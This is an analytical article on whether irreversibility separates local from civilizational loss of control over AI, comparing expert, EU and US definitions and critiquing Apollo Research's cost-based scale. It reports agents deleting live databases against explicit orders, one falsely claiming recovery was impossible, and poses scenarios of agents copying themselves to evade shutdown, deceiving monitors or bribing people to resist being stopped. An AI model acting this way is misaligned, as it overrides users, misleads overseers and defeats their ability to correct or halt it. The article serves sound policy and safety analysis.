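# Irreversibility as the dividing line between local and civilizational loss of control over AI

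## What separates a local loss of control over AI from a civilizational one?

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop one or more AI systems. Writers on AI safety and governance use the phrase for events of very different sizes, from a program that ignores a user's instructions and damages that user's files to a future in which no person or government can direct or stop the AI systems on which everyone depends. A local loss of control affects particular systems, organisations or places and leaves society's wider ability to respond intact. A civilizational loss of control removes humanity's ability to direct or stop AI systems that shape its future. One proposal distinguishes the two by irreversibility, the absence of any feasible way back to the earlier state.

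A well-documented local loss of control occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding tool from Replit. The tool builds and runs software from requests in ordinary English. About nine days into the project, it deleted the live database despite an order to make no further changes. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had warned the tool eleven times in capital letters.

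Lemkin then tried to find out whether anyone could undo the deletion. The tool wrongly reported that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because every version of the database was gone. LatestLY reproduced Lemkin's posts of 18 July 2025, which relay the tool's answer and then report that the rollback had worked. Lemkin and Replit agree that the data was recovered, but accounts differ on how. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually. According to SFist (2025), Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the tool's answer to hallucination, the tendency of such systems to produce confident false statements.

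Recovering the data also took no special knowledge. The Stack, a technology news site with little sympathy for Lemkin, noted that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the tool had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain its false answer. SaaStr nearly believed that answer, and for a while a recoverable event looked irreversible to the people involved.

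Now suppose AI systems run the power grids, payment systems, factories, armed forces and most government offices, and steer them towards ends that nobody chose. Orders to change course have no effect. Engineers who try to retrain the systems find that they no longer have access, or that other copies carry on as before. Switching everything off is not an option, either because the systems block every attempt or because cities would run short of food and water within days. There is no backup of the earlier world, and no outside company that could restore it.

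No civilizational loss of control over AI has happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, treats such scenarios as hypothetical. It notes that some experts consider them implausible, others consider them likely, and some give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects irreversible cases to range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and to last indefinitely.

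### Agents, and what it takes to control one

The tool in the Replit case was an AI agent. An agent connects a language model, which takes in and produces text, to software that can act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This loop can repeat many times without a person reading each step. The Stack reported that Lemkin's project used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their commands could reach live data because, as SaaStr explained, development work and the live application shared a single database. The agent didn't need to break in or have unusual skill to do the damage, because it already had access.

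To control an agent, a person must be able to direct it (get it to do what instructions require and not do what they forbid), change it (alter its model, settings or access) and stop it. In July 2025, Lemkin could not direct the agent, which acted against clear instructions. He also had limited power to change it, because Replit then offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit could change the agent and did so within days. The company could also stop the agent by withdrawing it, since it ran on Replit's platform.

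So the customer briefly lost some control, while the company stayed in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control always belongs to someone and exists at some level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

"Loss of control" can describe both a deleted database and the end of human self-government, partly because the phrase was already loose when AI researchers took it up. Charlotte Stix and co-workers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked at how other industries use it (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025). They found that in the car industry it can mean a rotation that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in aviation an aircraft's departure from its flightpath. Nuclear regulators apply it to both the runaway reaction at Chernobyl and a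 mislaid radioactive source, a range much like that of its use in AI.

The fear is also much older than the term "loss of control." Gruetzemacher traces the worry about intelligent machines back more than 150 years, to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Stix and colleagues found that most of the 130 works they reviewed do not contain the term, and they suspect it is too new. It seems to have come into common use just as agents began to have real accidents, and people applied it to both the accidents and the old fear.

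Chin and colleagues observe that writers often blur losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world, and imply that the first causes the second without always making clear how. People who assume this see a disobedient coding agent and a world beyond human direction as early and late stages of one process, so they naturally use one term for both. But to anyone who doubts the assumption, the shared term obscures how the first would lead to the second, which is the step that most needs an argument.

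Official documents also disagree about what counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues tested two definitions, each the product of long consultation, on a case in which a coding agent deleted a live database. The deletion counts as loss of control under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct a model. The definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* excludes it, because that definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and regaining control was simple in this case.

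### The irreversibility proposal

Under the simplest form of the irreversibility proposal, a loss of control is local if people can regain control afterwards, and civilizational if they cannot. Three alternative criteria are breadth (how much of the world an event reaches), the number of AI systems involved, and duration (how long control stays lost).

By this test the Replit deletion is local, and it would have been even if the backups had failed. SaaStr would then have lost its records for good, but Replit could still have restricted or withdrawn the agent. The test is whether the loss of control can be reversed, and an event can do permanent damage while leaving people fully able to control the system that caused it.

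Some much larger events also count as local. Suppose that a group of agents cut off the electricity in several countries for a month before engineers managed to shut the agents down. Many people would die, and "local" would be an odd word for it. Under the simple proposal, the event is still local because people can again decide what AI systems may do once the month is over. The label doesn't measure harm, so how bad an event was is a separate question.

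The simple proposal also has difficulty at the other end, with losses of control that are permanent but minor. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the 2025 safety report, notes that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". A weak program could copy itself from machine to machine, escape every attempt at deletion, and do little more than waste electricity. Nobody would ever control it again, so the proposal, read literally, would make this a civilizational event, which is absurd. To avoid that result, "control" has to mean humanity's control over the AI systems that shape its future, rather than somebody's control over every AI system. The proposal doesn't state this, but its supporters seem to need it.

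### What depends on the line

The distinction matters in practice because recoverable and unrecoverable events call for different kinds of work. After a recoverable event, people can repair the damage and learn from it. Within 72 hours of the incident, by SaaStr's count, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, access for the agent to Replit's documentation, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that developers previously had to set up the separation by hand. Replit's current documentation explains how to restore both databases. SaaStr welcomed most of the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

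In April 2026 an agent from the coding company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. A single command also removed the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that the hosting company, Railway, at first led PocketOS to believe it could not recover the data, but then recovered it, apparently in full.

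The flaw was that data deleted through Railway's API, which lets other programs send it commands, disappeared at once, while a person who deleted data through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the company had built most of its safeguards into its user interface, while agents tend to use the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

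Both companies discovered a weakness when it harmed them, and the harm was small enough for them to survive. A business that runs agents can decide how many such accidents it will tolerate, pay for backups, and tighten its rules after each one, which is how most engineering gets safer.

Learning from failures doesn't work when a loss of control is irreversible, because the people who should apply the lesson no longer can. Gruetzemacher builds a planning framework on this point, using a distinction from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. The first kind of loss needs a response plan, but a response to the second would achieve nothing, so the effort has to go into preventing it. Engineers can estimate how often agents delete databases by counting past cases, but nobody can do this for unrecoverable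 losses of control because there have been none. The argument for any precaution against them therefore has to rest on reasoning, tests and evidence from smaller events.

Using one term for both local and civilizational loss of control leads people to misjudge both. Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf": if every misbehaving agent counts as loss of control, people may come to dismiss the whole subject as speculative. They also expect real early warnings to become harder to recognise. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes the policy risk as overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises. The confusion also matters legally, because a California law and the European Code already attach duties to the phrase "loss of control".

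People have made both mistakes about the Replit deletion. Headlines described an agent "going rogue", and some records still make the event sound worse than it was. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, attributes "permanent data loss" to the agent, though the entry does not represent the OECD's official views. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* correctly records that the agent was wrong about the rollback, but its title still refers to a loss of production data. A researcher searching such entries for irreversible events could easily count this one by mistake.

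The Stack, by contrast, called the affair a social media storm in a teacup. The stakes were indeed small, since Lemkin had put the "production" project together in days to see what the tool could do, but the agent's behavior still matters. It had wide access, acted against repeated and explicit instructions, and then gave a false account of whether anyone could repair the damage. For a test that depends on recoverability, the false account is the most worrying of the three, because the people judging whether the event was reversible were relying on the system that had caused it. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such an answer and check it for himself.

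## Which definitions and laws ask whether control can be regained?

Several expert definitions of loss of control include a test of whether people can regain control, but the main laws and official codes that use the phrase do not. The irreversibility proposal uses this test to separate local from civilizational losses of control, whereas the experts use it to define loss of control itself. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for example, counts only cases with no clear way to regain control, so a deleted database falls outside its definition. Combining that definition with the proposal's dividing line would leave almost nothing to classify as local.

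### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible"

In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* did not yet include a recovery test in its definition of loss of control. It described scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents", even when the harm they cause has become clear. (General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task.) The interim report does mention "irreversible" loss of control elsewhere, which suggests that it also allows for a reversible kind.

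The definition of loss of control gained a clause about regaining control in January 2025. It now required that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Even without the new clause, the word "anyone" makes the definition narrow. It excludes an agent that ignores its user but still depends on a company that can switch it off, and a stolen system that the thief now directs.

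The next edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the second half of the definition. Its chapter on loss of control describes AI systems outside anyone's control, with "regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible".

Suppose an AI system has copied itself throughout a large cloud provider's data centres, and the engineers know how to remove it. They must switch off every machine, wipe it and rebuild it from clean copies, which will take three weeks and leave hospitals and banks without their records in the meantime. Read literally, the 2025 wording doesn't count this as a loss of control, because the path to regaining control is clear. The 2026 wording does, because that path is extremely expensive. Apollo Research pointed out in November 2025 that the older wording left such cases unsettled.

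The change also excludes some cases that the 2025 wording covered. Suppose that on Monday nobody knows how to stop a runaway agent, and on Wednesday an engineer discovers that cancelling a single password will do it. The agent met the 2025 test on Monday, when there was no clear path to regaining control, but it never met the 2026 test, because regaining control was easy all along. The 2026 wording depends on how hard recovery actually is, which people may learn only later, rather than on whether they can see a way to recover at the time. Lemkin faced a similar situation when his deleted Replit data seemed permanently lost but turned out to be recoverable.

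Bengio, Clare and colleagues give no figure for "extremely costly" and do not specify whose costs they mean. Their glossary keeps the older wording, "no clear path to regaining control". Within the chapter, one passage describes loss-of-control scenarios in general as difficult to recover from. A later passage describes the chapter's subject as "particularly severe scenarios" with that feature, which suggests that there are milder ones without it. On the second reading, a recoverable loss of control is possible but outside the chapter's scope.

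In another respect, the 2026 edition covers less than the previous one. The 2025 edition distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems work against people's efforts to control them, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop overseeing them. The 2026 chapter covers only the active kind, and a separate chapter on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind. The loss of control chapter might therefore exclude a country that could no longer run its courts without AI, even if control would be extremely costly to regain.

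### Other expert definitions

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, used nearly the same words as the 2025 safety report. It referred to advanced AI systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). In their July 2026 update to the agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues dropped the mention of AGI and explicitly included cases where people passively cede control, but kept "no clear path to regaining control" word for word.

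The Singapore Consensus was still using the older wording five months after the safety report moved to "extremely costly or impossible". The two documents share contributors, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. The 2026 change therefore doesn't establish a settled shift in expert opinion, and may only be one writing team's attempt at a clearer sentence.

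In the July 2026 text, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report fears that some agents may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", and mention existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own running. People might never be able to remove such programs from the internet. The 2025 safety report notes that computer viruses have spread in much the same way for decades without bringing the internet down. An agent that could not be removed would be outside anyone's control with no path back, so it would meet the recovery clause even if the internet kept working. The simple irreversibility proposal had the same difficulty with the weak program that copies itself.

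*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control in terms of a single operator. Control is lost when an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". An operator who can still do any one of the three has not lost control. The paper's introduction has a slightly different version, in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcomes, or "revert the system to a previous safe state".

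The two wordings can classify ordinary cases differently. Suppose a clinic's agent emails patients' records to strangers before anyone can step in. The clinic can restore the agent to yesterday's settings in a minute, but it can't unsend the emails. It has lost control under the first wording but not under the second. The first wording mixes lasting damage with lost control, so many accidents with permanent results would count as losses of control if nobody had managed to prevent or limit them. Both wordings also set a lower bar than "anyone's control", since an operator may be helpless when the company that built the system is not.

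Other expert bodies leave recovery out of their definitions. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) cover situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and which lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This suits emergency planning, because a definition limited to events beyond recovery would exclude those that emergency services could still help contain. They accept that containment might fail if AI systems gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They also found no clear threshold in company safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that governments agree on a shared definition.

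The 2025 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety was signed in Shanghai by experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations. As Apollo Research reproduces it, the statement begins almost exactly like the safety report's definition, with general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside of anyone's control, but it replaces the clause about regaining control with "posing catastrophic and existential risks". The seriousness of the event therefore depends on how much harm it threatens, rather than on how hard it is to undo, as in the safety report. A system could easily meet one condition without the other. Control over the self-copying pest cannot be regained, though it threatens little harm, while an agent in charge of a dam might threaten thousands of people for an hour before an engineer cuts the power.

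The broadest expert definition of loss of control is in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in China. The paper notes that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition, and proposes that control is lost when either an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended or people cannot exercise effective oversight and intervention. Because either condition is enough, an ordinary malfunction qualifies. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the paper, also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions as well as supporting it, and "effective control" requires proof of direct orders for particular acts. Both tests measure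 how much control someone has at a given moment, not whether lost control can be regained.

### What is irreversible under European rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition sets no condition on how long the loss lasts or whether people can regain control. The rest of the definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full, lists possible sources of these risks, including a mismatch with human intentions, self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

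The Code defines loss of control as a risk, not an event, so companies mainly apply the definition before anything goes wrong. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control, then decide whether each is acceptable and reduce it if not. A broad definition does little harm here, since a company that finds only a mild risk of disobedience can record the finding and continue. The same breadth would cause more trouble in a rule on reporting incidents, because companies would have to file a report whenever a coding agent disobeyed.

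The Code also mentions reversibility in an appendix on the systemic risks that companies have to look for beyond the specified four. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises the subjects these risks can concern, such as public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. The appendix also has two lists of characteristics. The essential ones are that the risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, that it has a significant impact on the European market, and that its effects can spread at scale. Difficulty of reversal is only in the second list, of characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, alongside speed and a tendency to set off further risks. This characteristic covers both permanent changes and those that would take extraordinary effort to repair, much like the "extremely costly or impossible" of the 2026 safety report.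 Irreversibility therefore makes a risk more serious under the Code, but a risk can be systemic without it.

The Code is a voluntary way to meet binding legal duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it, in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, as one way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The Act's obligations for these providers began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act the Commission can fine them from 2 August 2026.

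The AI Act uses the word "irreversible" in its definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a breach of European law that protects fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, or "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Only the infrastructure clause requires irreversibility. It also has the shortest reporting deadline. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives two days under the Code, against five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

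A local event can meet this condition. Suppose the AI system running a small town's waterworks drives the pumps until they burn out, and a minute later an engineer switches the system off and runs what is left by hand. The disruption could well be serious and irreversible in the Act's sense, because the pumps are permanently lost, even though the people in charge lost control of only one system for a minute.

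How strictly to read "irreversible" is harder to settle. The town can buy new pumps, and if replacing them reverses the disruption, hardly any damage to infrastructure is irreversible and the clause would almost never apply. The word presumably means something weaker, perhaps that the operator can't simply restart what was there before. In the Act it describes how infrastructure operates, while in the irreversibility proposal it has to describe humanity's control over AI. If a treaty or statute used "irreversible" to mark off civilizational events without naming what cannot be reversed, courts and companies could apply it to local damage like the town's burnt-out pumps.

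Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread "irreversibly" after release because nobody can recall the copies. Developers routinely publish such models. Each release is permanent, but none has so far ended people's wider ability to govern AI.

### California's injury test and a bill in Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The law does not define loss of control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services,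 or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 sets much higher thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of conduct covered: evading the control of the model's developer or user, giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If such a risk materialises, the resulting harm is also a critical safety incident.

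Neither threshold depends on whether control can be regained. The clause on loss of control would cover a model that slipped out of its developer's control for ten minutes and crushed a warehouse worker's hand, but not one that escaped permanently and injured nobody. The second model might still be reportable under a separate clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is a sensible choice for a reporting law because doctors can establish an injury within 15 days, while it could take years to learn whether control is permanently lost. But the events most relevant to civilizational loss of control, in which a system escapes and does nothing visible for a time, may enter the state's records only if someone catches the deception.

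Harm that SB 53 counts as "catastrophic" can also be far from "civilizational". Society recovers from train crashes that kill more than 50 people, and from single hurricanes that do many times $1 billion in damage.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Congress in September 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of several kinds of AI incident, including loss-of-control scenarios. The bill's definition of such a scenario, as reproduced by Apollo Research, lists seven kinds of behaviour by an AI system, any one of which is enough. They include behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The last on the list is behaving unpredictably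 "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Those closing words most naturally apply only to the last item, because semicolons separate the items in the list. If they applied to every item, the definition would be quite narrow. On the natural reading, the Replit deletion was a loss-of-control scenario, and so is any chatbot that answers in French after being told to use English. As with the European Code, this breadth matters less than it might, because the definition is used to set what a government department studies, but it would matter a great deal if the same definition were used in another law to decide who pays a fine.

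### One escape under every definition

Applying all of these texts to one event shows how they differ in practice. Suppose a parcel company uses an AI agent to book deliveries and buy fuel. On Monday morning the staff order it to stop, but it has already copied its program to a rented server, and the copy keeps placing orders. The staff delete the original, see that orders are still going out, and can't find their source. On Wednesday morning the server's owner traces the copy and deletes it. Nobody is harmed, and the company has lost a few thousand dollars. The agent relies throughout on a frontier model, so the laws on advanced models could apply, but that model never leaves its developer's computers.

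| Definition or law | Does it test whether control can return? | Does the two-day escape count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Interim Report*, 2024 | No | No. Society could still constrain the agent. |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Yes: "no clear path" | Probably not. The server's owner offered a path, though the staff did not see it at first. |
| Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026 | Yes: "extremely costly or impossible" | No. Regaining control was cheap. |
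| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Yes: "no clear path" | Probably not, for the same reason as in the 2025 safety report. |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Yes: ability to "revert" | Probably not. The company could cancel orders and, with help, remove the copy. |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | No | Doubtful. Oversight failed, but a catastrophe was hardly possible. |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | No | No. The agent posed no catastrophic risk. |
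| Tsinghua CISS | No | Yes. The agent departed from its intended objectives. |
| EU Code of Practice, definition of loss of control | No | Yes. The staff could not reliably direct or stop it. |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Only for disruption of infrastructure | No. None of the listed harms occurred. |
| California's SB 53, loss-of-control clause | No | No. Nobody was injured. |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Yes. The agent subverted a shutdown. |

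The answer is clearly yes for three of the twelve rows, but none of those three includes a recovery test. Some of the other answers depend on when someone asks. On Monday evening, orders were still going out and the staff had no idea where the copy was, so they could fairly have claimed that there was no clear path to regaining control. By Wednesday that claim was false, and the 2025 wording does not specify which day counts.

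If one of the agent's orders sent a van onto a closed road and the driver broke an arm, SB 53's clause on loss of control could apply. The European definition of a serious incident could too, if the injury were grave enough. The expert definitions in the safety reports would still exclude the event, because control would be no harder to regain than before.

Suppose instead that nobody ever finds the copy and it keeps ordering small amounts of fuel for years. This meets the recovery test, and the agent is out of control under both the 2025 and the 2026 wording. The clause in SB 53 doesn't apply because nobody is hurt, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't apply either. California law therefore covers the case of the injured driver but not this one, while the safety reports do the reverse. Humanity can still direct AI in both cases.

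## How does Apollo Research's scale separate bounded from strict loss of control?

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control in three degrees, whereas most definitions give a yes-or-no answer. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it, perhaps with heavy losses. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and the standard example is human extinction.

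Apollo's Bounded and Strict categories resemble local and civilizational loss of control. People can eventually contain a Bounded event but never a Strict one, so the line between them should mark where an event becomes irreversible. Whether it does depends on how Apollo places events on the scale.

The scale measures severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and stopping the harmful process it has already begun. If an AI system releases a virus and engineers then shut the system down, they have done the first, but the epidemic continues.

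Stix and colleagues explain persistence with a row of falling dominoes. Interrupting the harm means stopping the row partway, which doesn't require standing the fallen dominoes back up. Persistence therefore leaves out restoration, the repair of what an event damaged. Suppose an agent deletes the only scans of a manuscript that had already burned, and the library switches the agent off a minute later. This event has almost no persistence, even though the scans are gone for good.

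Apollo counts only the upper two degrees of its scale as loss of control. It classes the Replit deletion as a Deviation, along with a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator. A *Washington Post* columnist had told Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before taking irreversible actions, including purchases. An action that the developer considers irreversible can therefore still fall at the bottom of Apollo's scale.

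### How twelve scenarios got a price

Stix and colleagues derived the three degrees from a review of 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, which they filtered in three steps. The first kept works that contained a scenario, either a detailed story of how an outcome came about or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause one. The second kept scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the European Code of Practice, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios remained. The third kept those with outcomes specific enough to put a dollar figure on, which left twelve.

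For half of the twelve scenarios, the team found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster. They made rough calculations for the rest. In one scenario, AI systems impose blackouts to balance the electricity grid. The team assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, and multiplied the missing electricity by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. For human extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with $600 trillion, a figure from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner that values each life at $50,000.

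The table gives their estimates, with the score that each one produces on Apollo's scale of 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to other computers and robs banks | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems impose blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
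| Military AI draws the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Cyber Chain Reaction: security software paralyses the US | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Bioweapons cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| A plague kills 25 to 35 per cent of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
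| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | 100 | Strict |

Eight of the twelve scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. In one of the four, from the *AI 2027* forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the few survivors. Extinction is the only case where loss of control is indisputably irreversible, because nobody is left to regain it.

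The twelve scenarios come from only eight of the 130 works, and two of those eight supply half of them. Two scenarios are the best and worst endings of a single story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies run the economy and people must agree on when and how to physically stop them. The loss of control is the same in both, and only the ending decides the degree. The event is Bounded if people stop the companies in time, though decades of hardship follow, and Strict if humanity perishes first.

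All twelve scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, the threshold below which Apollo calls an event a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" doesn't refer to smaller events. This inference is weak because they chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write such works mostly want to describe disasters. Small accidents turn up in news reports and incident databases. Most of the 130 works also never use the phrase "loss of control", so they are poor evidence of what it means to the people who do use it.

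The eight-to-four split between Bounded and Strict scenarios doesn't show how likely each degree is, and Stix and colleagues decline to estimate that. They suspect that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They also offer two explanations for why Strict scenarios are rarer than Bounded ones. Extinction involves so many unknowns that it is hard to narrate clearly, and there may not be many ways for it to happen.

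### From dollars to a score

The score comes from a formula:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so log10(1,000) is 3. The estimated cost of extinction is roughly $550 trillion, or 5.5 × 10^14 dollars, which has a logarithm of about 14.74. A loss of $1 scores 0, a loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. Operator's purchase of eggs scores 10 on this scale.

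For the $1.4 billion Deviation threshold, the logarithm is about 9.146. Dividing by 14.74 and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 62. For an event that costs $30 billion, the logarithm is about 10.477 and the score is 71. Stix and colleagues describe their scenarios as costing $30 billion or more, but the least costly one in their appendix is the $3 billion bank robbery, which scores 64, only two points above the Deviation threshold.

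The $1.4 billion figure is Apollo's inflation-adjusted version of a threshold set by the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2011, the department counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused $1 billion of damage. This was the highest of its economic thresholds. The threshold for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. If an escaped AI system attacked a power grid and did $500 million of damage, the event would exceed the department's threshold for infrastructure, but it would score 59 on Apollo's chart and be classed as only a Deviation.

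A logarithmic scale makes sense for costs that range from $3 billion to more than $500 trillion, since an ordinary scale would crowd the smaller events together. But it also makes differences near the top look small. A plague that kills 25 to 35 per cent of humanity, after which the survivors could rebuild, is about 4.5 points from extinction. The same distance separates the $1.4 billion threshold from the $6.32 billion email assistant, a difference of only a few billion dollars.

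Stix and colleagues draw the line between Bounded and Strict loss of control at existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. They found no figure for it in the literature and call their own threshold illustrative. In practice, the figure doesn't determine which scenarios are Strict. They assigned four scenarios a cost of $543.5 trillion because everyone dies in them. At Posner's $50,000 a life, the deaths of today's eight billion people would come to $400 trillion. That scores only 99, which would put extinction in the Bounded category, where nobody would place it.

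### One number on both axes

Apollo's chart plots severity on one axis and persistence on the other, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both, so every scenario lies on a diagonal line. They found persistence too hard to estimate separately, since few of the scenarios discuss it in any detail, and they judged the two measures "quasi-equivalent" for the cases on the chart. The chart therefore holds no more information than a single list of dollar figures.

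Apollo Research has reasons for thinking that cost rises with persistence. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises all link longer events to larger losses. But this evidence compares events of the same kind. That a ten-day blackout costs more than a one-day blackout in the same city doesn't mean that the costlier of two quite different disasters is harder to stop. A nuclear exchange could be over in an hour, while a minor computer worm can circulate for decades and cost very little.

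The two lowest-cost scenarios in the table show how badly this scoring can go wrong. The bank-robbing system, from a paper by Rohin Shah and co-authors, hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself and bribes people with stolen money. Anyone who tries to stop it has their bank account emptied and is harassed online. It scores 64 for persistence. The email assistant, another of Critch and Russell's stories, gradually makes people more anxious about writing to each other and quicker to take offence. It scores 66, which rates it as slightly harder to stop than the bank-robbing system. Everyone takes years to notice the email assistant's effect, but nothing in the story suggests that it would resist once its makers decided to change it.

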